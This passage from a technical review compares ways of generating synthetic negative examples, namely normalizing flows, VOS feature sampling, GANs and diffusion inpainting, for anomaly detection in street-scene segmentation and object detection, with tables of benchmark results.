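| Method | Negatives | Open-mIoU, Pascal | FPR95, Pascal | Open-mIoU, COCO20/80 | FPR95, COCO20/80 |
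|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | None | 13.2 | 56.5 | 9.8 | 63.5 |
| DenseHybrid | ADE20k | 41.0 | 43.0 | 14.7 | 61.7 |
| SynDenseHybrid | Flow | 33.9 | 46.8 | 16.3 | 59.7 |

Both tests are hard because the unknown classes outnumber the known ones by more than three to one, and some look very similar to known classes, such as the zebra (unknown) and the horse (known). Without unknown objects, the same networks reach an mIoU of more than 90% after training on Pascal and more than 75% after training on COCO. At an open-mIoU of about 15%, every method has lost most of its accuracy on the known classes.

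The way the images were prepared may help to explain why photographs did better in the first test. Grcić and Šegvić painted the background of every Pascal training image in a single average colour, so that the network would not learn unknown objects as part of the background. Much of what the flow could learn from was therefore flat colour, whereas the ADE20k photographs contained the missing textures. The paper describes no repainting of the COCO images, which already show a wide range of content.

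ADE20k also contains chairs, sofas, people and cars, which are all known classes here, and the paper does not report removing them from the negatives. If they remained, the network learned to reject some objects that it should have recognised. But this problem would affect both tests, so it cannot explain the reversal by itself.

The flow for the COCO20/80 test was pre-trained on road scenes rather than COCO, then trained jointly for only five epochs. It is unlikely to have modelled everyday photographs very accurately, yet its patches gave slightly better results than real ones. This fits the earlier finding that pre-training the flow adds little. However, the advantage is only 1.6 points of open-mIoU, and Grcić and Šegvić do not report the variation across repeated runs.

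### Negatives in feature space

*VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) generates synthetic negatives as feature vectors instead of images, because modelling many thousands of pixel values is difficult. Its task is object detection, in which a network draws a box around each object and assigns it a class. The network's last layer computes the logits for each box from a single feature vector.

VOS assumes that the feature vectors $h$ of each known class $k$ follow a Gaussian distribution with its own mean $\mu_k$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ common to all classes. It estimates both from recent training objects. The log-density of a vector $v$ is then

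$$\ln p_k(v) = \text{constant} - \tfrac12\, d^2, \qquad d^2 = (v-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (v-\mu_k),$$

where $d$ is the distance from the class centre, measured relative to the spread of the data. For each class, VOS draws 10,000 vectors and keeps the one with the lowest density as a negative.

In a space of many dimensions, the least likely of 10,000 draws is only slightly farther from the centre than a typical draw. With 1,000 dimensions, $d^2$ averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 45, and the largest value among 10,000 draws is about 1,175. That draw's distance from the centre is $\sqrt{1175} \approx 34.3$, about 8% more than the typical 31.6. If the Gaussian is accurate, the negatives therefore lie just outside the bulk of the class.

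During training, the last layer turns the synthetic vectors into logits, and a small extra network learns to separate their energies from those of real objects. Du and colleagues tested several alternatives to these vectors with the same loss, using Pascal VOC for the known classes and COCO for the unknown objects.

| Source of outliers | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| None (energy score) | 83.7 |
| GAN images | 83.7 |
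| Gaussian noise as features | 86.0 |
| VOS | 88.7 |
| Real photographs from OpenImages | 90.2 |

GAN images brought no improvement, while noise gave almost half the gain that VOS did. Real photographs were tested in a separate comparison with a uniform-target loss. Du and colleagues removed photographs that overlapped with the known classes, but they do not mention removing the categories of the unknown COCO objects. Some of the remaining 1.5-point advantage could come from overlap with those unknown categories.

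Kumar, Šegvić and colleagues (2023) point out in *Normalizing Flow based Feature Synthesis for Outlier-Aware Object Detection* that when VOS samples each class separately, a negative drawn from one class can be a typical member of another. Suppose that two classes in one dimension have centres at 0 and 4 and a standard deviation of 1. A draw of 3.7 from the first class is extremely unlikely, so VOS could choose it as a negative, but it lies only 0.3 from the centre of the second class. Training on it would teach the network to reject typical members of the second class.

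To avoid false outliers, Kumar and colleagues use a single flow for the features of all the classes. At each step the flow generates a batch of feature vectors, and the one with the lowest density under the whole flow becomes the negative. To measure the effect of false outliers, they also tested a corrected version of VOS that discards any negative with a higher density under another class. FPR95 in these experiments is the share of unknown objects that pass as known when the detector accepts 95% of known objects. With COCO as the source of unknown objects, FPR95 was 48.2% for VOS, 45.6% for the corrected VOS and 44.2% for the flow. With OpenImages, it was 52.7%, 48.0% and 45.1%. Removing the false outliers accounts for more than 60% of the flow's improvement over VOS on both datasets. It also raised the training time of VOS from 2.4 to 7.4 hours, while training with the flow took 2.2 hours.

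Drawing larger batches helped at first, but beyond a certain size the least likely vector in each batch was too far from the known data to be useful. Kumar and colleagues also tried moving all the negatives to the edge of the data, at the density of the least likely real object. This worked less well than taking the lowest-density samples, some of which lie farther out. Vernekar and colleagues had seen a similar effect in two dimensions, where negatives close to the data left the network confident about points farther away.

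The JS loss that NFlowJS uses did poorly here, with an FPR95 of 52.8%, compared with 44.2% for a loss that separates the energies of real and generated features. Although the JS loss suits realistic patches of road, it is apparently not the best choice for feature vectors selected for their low density.

### Features, GANs and flows compared in segmentation

Grcić and colleagues adapted VOS to segmentation and compared it with patches generated by a GAN and by a flow on the validation images of AnomalyTrack and ObstacleTrack. They did not pre-train the flow before joint training, so pre-training gave it no advantage.

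| Negatives | AP, AnomalyTrack (%) | FPR95, AnomalyTrack (%) | AP, ObstacleTrack (%) | FPR95, ObstacleTrack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOS features | 56.7 | 28.0 | 81.8 | 3.9 |
| GAN patches | 56.1 | 26.1 | 80.8 | 3.6 |
| Flow patches | 61.4 | 21.7 | 94.9 | 0.1 |

VOS may perform worse because its negatives enter the network just before the last layer. Training on them can change how that layer treats an unusual feature vector, but not how the earlier layers produce it, so it cannot correct feature collapse. A patch in the image passes through the whole network, so training on it can change every layer. However, feature vectors have no pasted edges, which the network could otherwise use to recognize negatives.

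Grcić and colleagues describe the comparison as conclusive evidence for the flow, and attribute its advantage to better coverage of the street content. The flow beats the GAN on ObstacleTrack and AnomalyTrack in both papers, and also on the aerial images, but the size of the gap varies. GAN patches reached 80.8% on ObstacleTrack and 56.1% on AnomalyTrack with the NFlowJS method, compared with 44.9% and 72.8% with DenseHybrid. Both papers used the same type of network and the same street image collections. The loss and score therefore affect the usefulness of a generator about as much as the choice of generator does.

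The coverage explanation is also untested, because the GAN and the flow differ in architecture, stability and sharpness as well as in training objective. Grcić and colleagues report that replacing DenseFlow with the older Real NVP lowered detection performance, although both are flows trained by maximum likelihood. A diffusion model trained only on street images would be a useful comparison.

### Painting named objects into the street

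Most recent work on synthetic negatives uses large diffusion models trained on web images. In inpainting, such a model fills a masked area to match both a text prompt and the surrounding image. It can add a sofa to a road with a plausible shadow and no hard edge. But the prompt has to name the object, so someone must first decide which unknown objects to add.

De Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2024), in *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation*, compared negatives made with their inpainting method, POC, with COCO negatives. On Fishyscapes LostAndFound, using either of two POC image sets instead of COCO raised the AP of RPL, a detector that scores single pixels, from 58.4% to 74.2% or 69.2%. Mask2Anomaly's AP rose from 64.5% to 68.8% or 73.0%. On ObstacleTrack, the choice of negatives changed AP by two points at most.

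On AnomalyTrack, POC did not help RPL. One POC set matched COCO's AP of 78.3%, but the other lowered it to 68.0% and raised FPR95 from 18.1% to 46.8%, worse than RPL's 39.6% before training on negatives. For DenseHybrid, Stable Diffusion images were the best source of negatives on LostAndFound but a poor one on ObstacleTrack.

ClimaDrive, the generator that Liu and colleagues built to make ClimaOoD, produces the whole street scene as well as the object. They trained four detectors on ClimaOoD and compared each with the same detector trained on its original data. AP rose in 14 of 16 comparisons, and the average gain was 2.9 points (the paper states 3.25). The gain averaged 4.7 points on Fishyscapes LostAndFound, 3.8 on RoadAnomaly, 1.8 on ObstacleTrack and 1.4 on AnomalyTrack. The starting figures differ a lot from those on the hidden tests. For example, UNO starts at 80.1% on ObstacleTrack,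 while Mu and colleagues list 93.2%. Liu and colleagues may have used the small validation sets, in which case gains of one or two points mean little.

Liu and colleagues trained RbA and RPL on three datasets of equal size to find out what caused the gains. On AnomalyTrack, RbA's AP was 89.4% with the original mixture of pasted and inpainted objects, 90.2% with ClimaOoD's city streets in clear weather and 91.3% with all of its scenes and weather. RPL's was 88.5%, 89.8% and 91.1%. About half of the small gain therefore came from the greater variety of streets and weather, and the rest from the way the images were made. On ObstacleTrack, RPL improved slightly while RbA became slightly worse, which they attribute to the obstacles' small size.

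### Checking what the model painted

In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) used Stable Diffusion to paint objects into street scenes, either over existing objects, such as cars, or onto free parts of the road. The painted objects came from a list of 90 that ChatGPT produced when asked for objects that would be unusual in a street. Diffusion models do not always paint what the prompt describes, so their method, SynOE-OD, includes a check for this.

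A second model, Grounding DINO, checks each result by looking for objects that match a text description. If it finds the new object, it draws a tighter box around the object. If it finds nothing, SynOE-OD discards the box. If the prompt asks for a penguin in place of a car but Stable Diffusion paints another car, SynOE-OD restores the original car and its label. Restoring 1,307 such cars raised AP for cars from 51.0% to 54.7%, because the detector no longer learned from cars labelled as unknown.

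The result was 10,702 street images with 15,604 painted outliers and 82,197 known objects. Ilyas and colleagues used these images to train ordinary object detectors with one extra class for unknown objects, then tested the detectors on three sets of real images. The AP in the table is for boxes and is averaged over several thresholds for overlap with the true box, so it is not comparable with the pixel AP used in segmentation.

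| Share of painted images used | Known objects | LostAndFound | Road obstacles | Web photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4 | 5.2 | 12.0 | 2.4 |
| 25% | 40.0 | 29.9 | 46.4 | 26.1 |
| 100% | 38.7 | 32.2 | 48.7 | 26.0 |

Training on a quarter of the painted images gave most of the benefit, with almost no loss of performance on the known classes. The gains are large partly because an ordinary detector learns to treat everything unlabeled as background, so it often draws no box around an unknown object. VOS cannot correct this because it only scores boxes that the detector has already drawn. When Ilyas and colleagues retrained VOS on the same street images, it found 16 of 557 road obstacles, while SynOE-OD found 474. A segmentation network scores every pixel, so no object goes unscored for lack of a box.

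All these gains are on real photographs, so the detectors cannot have learned only to recognise the traces of Stable Diffusion. They may still have learned to use those traces as an extra clue, which is useless on the road. SynOE-OD could have reduced this risk by keeping the accidental cars in the images with the label "car", so that the detector also saw generated objects that were not anomalies. ClimaDrive reduces the risk by using a diffusion model to generate the road and buildings around the object as well.

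### Overlap through prompts and training data

Generated objects were supposed to avoid overlap between negatives and test anomalies, but the overlap can return if the prompts name objects that are also in the test sets. In the SynOE-OD study, this was true of 20 of the 90 prompted objects. Ilyas and colleagues removed these 20 and retrained the detectors. As a control, they instead removed 20 other objects, such as lamps and printers, which left almost exactly the same number of outliers. The earlier studies with real photographs included no such experiment. The table again gives AP for boxes.

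| Detector | Outliers in training | Road obstacles | Web photographs | LostAndFound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-DETR (ResNet-50) | All 90 kinds | 48.7 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| | Without 20 that occur in the tests | 47.2 | 25.8 | 30.5 |
| | Without 20 others | 48.3 | 25.9 | 31.5 |
| Grounding DINO | All 90 kinds | not listed here | 29.3 | 29.2 |
| | Without 20 that occur in the tests | not listed here | 28.4 | 25.6 |
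| | Without 20 others | not listed here | 27.7 | 25.1 |

For the first detector, removing the overlapping kinds lowered the score by at most 1.1 points more than removing the others. For Grounding DINO, it lowered the score slightly less. The loss on LostAndFound, about four points in both cases, therefore seems to come from having fewer kinds of outlier rather than from which kinds were removed. Direct overlap had very little effect here compared with the total gain of more than 20 points on every test set.

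This experiment does not answer the question for photographs in segmentation, and it tests only one form of overlap. Related objects stayed on the prompt list, and both detectors started with weights trained on large labelled datasets. The first had already learned to detect the 80 object categories in COCO, including dogs and sports balls, and removing an object from the prompts does not erase what the weights already encode about it.

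The diffusion model's own training images are probably a smaller concern. Stable Diffusion's training data certainly includes dogs, but a detector trained on its pictures of kites and lamps gets no images of dogs unless the model adds one unprompted. Grcić and Šegvić nevertheless separate Stable Diffusion from the other generators in their comparison, because it was trained on about two billion images and the others only on street scenes. This separation is justified for testing whether a detector can work without outside data, but it matters less to someone who simply wants a better detector.

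There are more doubts about the test scores for ClimaOoD, because Liu and colleagues do not report comparing their 93 kinds of anomaly with those in the real test sets. They also judged versions of their generator by how closely its images resembled those in AnomalyTrack, then used AnomalyTrack to measure the benefit of training on the generated images. Even if the two sets have no objects in common, this could favour training images that resemble the test images in object size, position or general appearance. A flow trained on street scenes needs no prompts and has no access to the test anomalies, but Grcić and Šegvić accept that it will never generate objects such as sofas.
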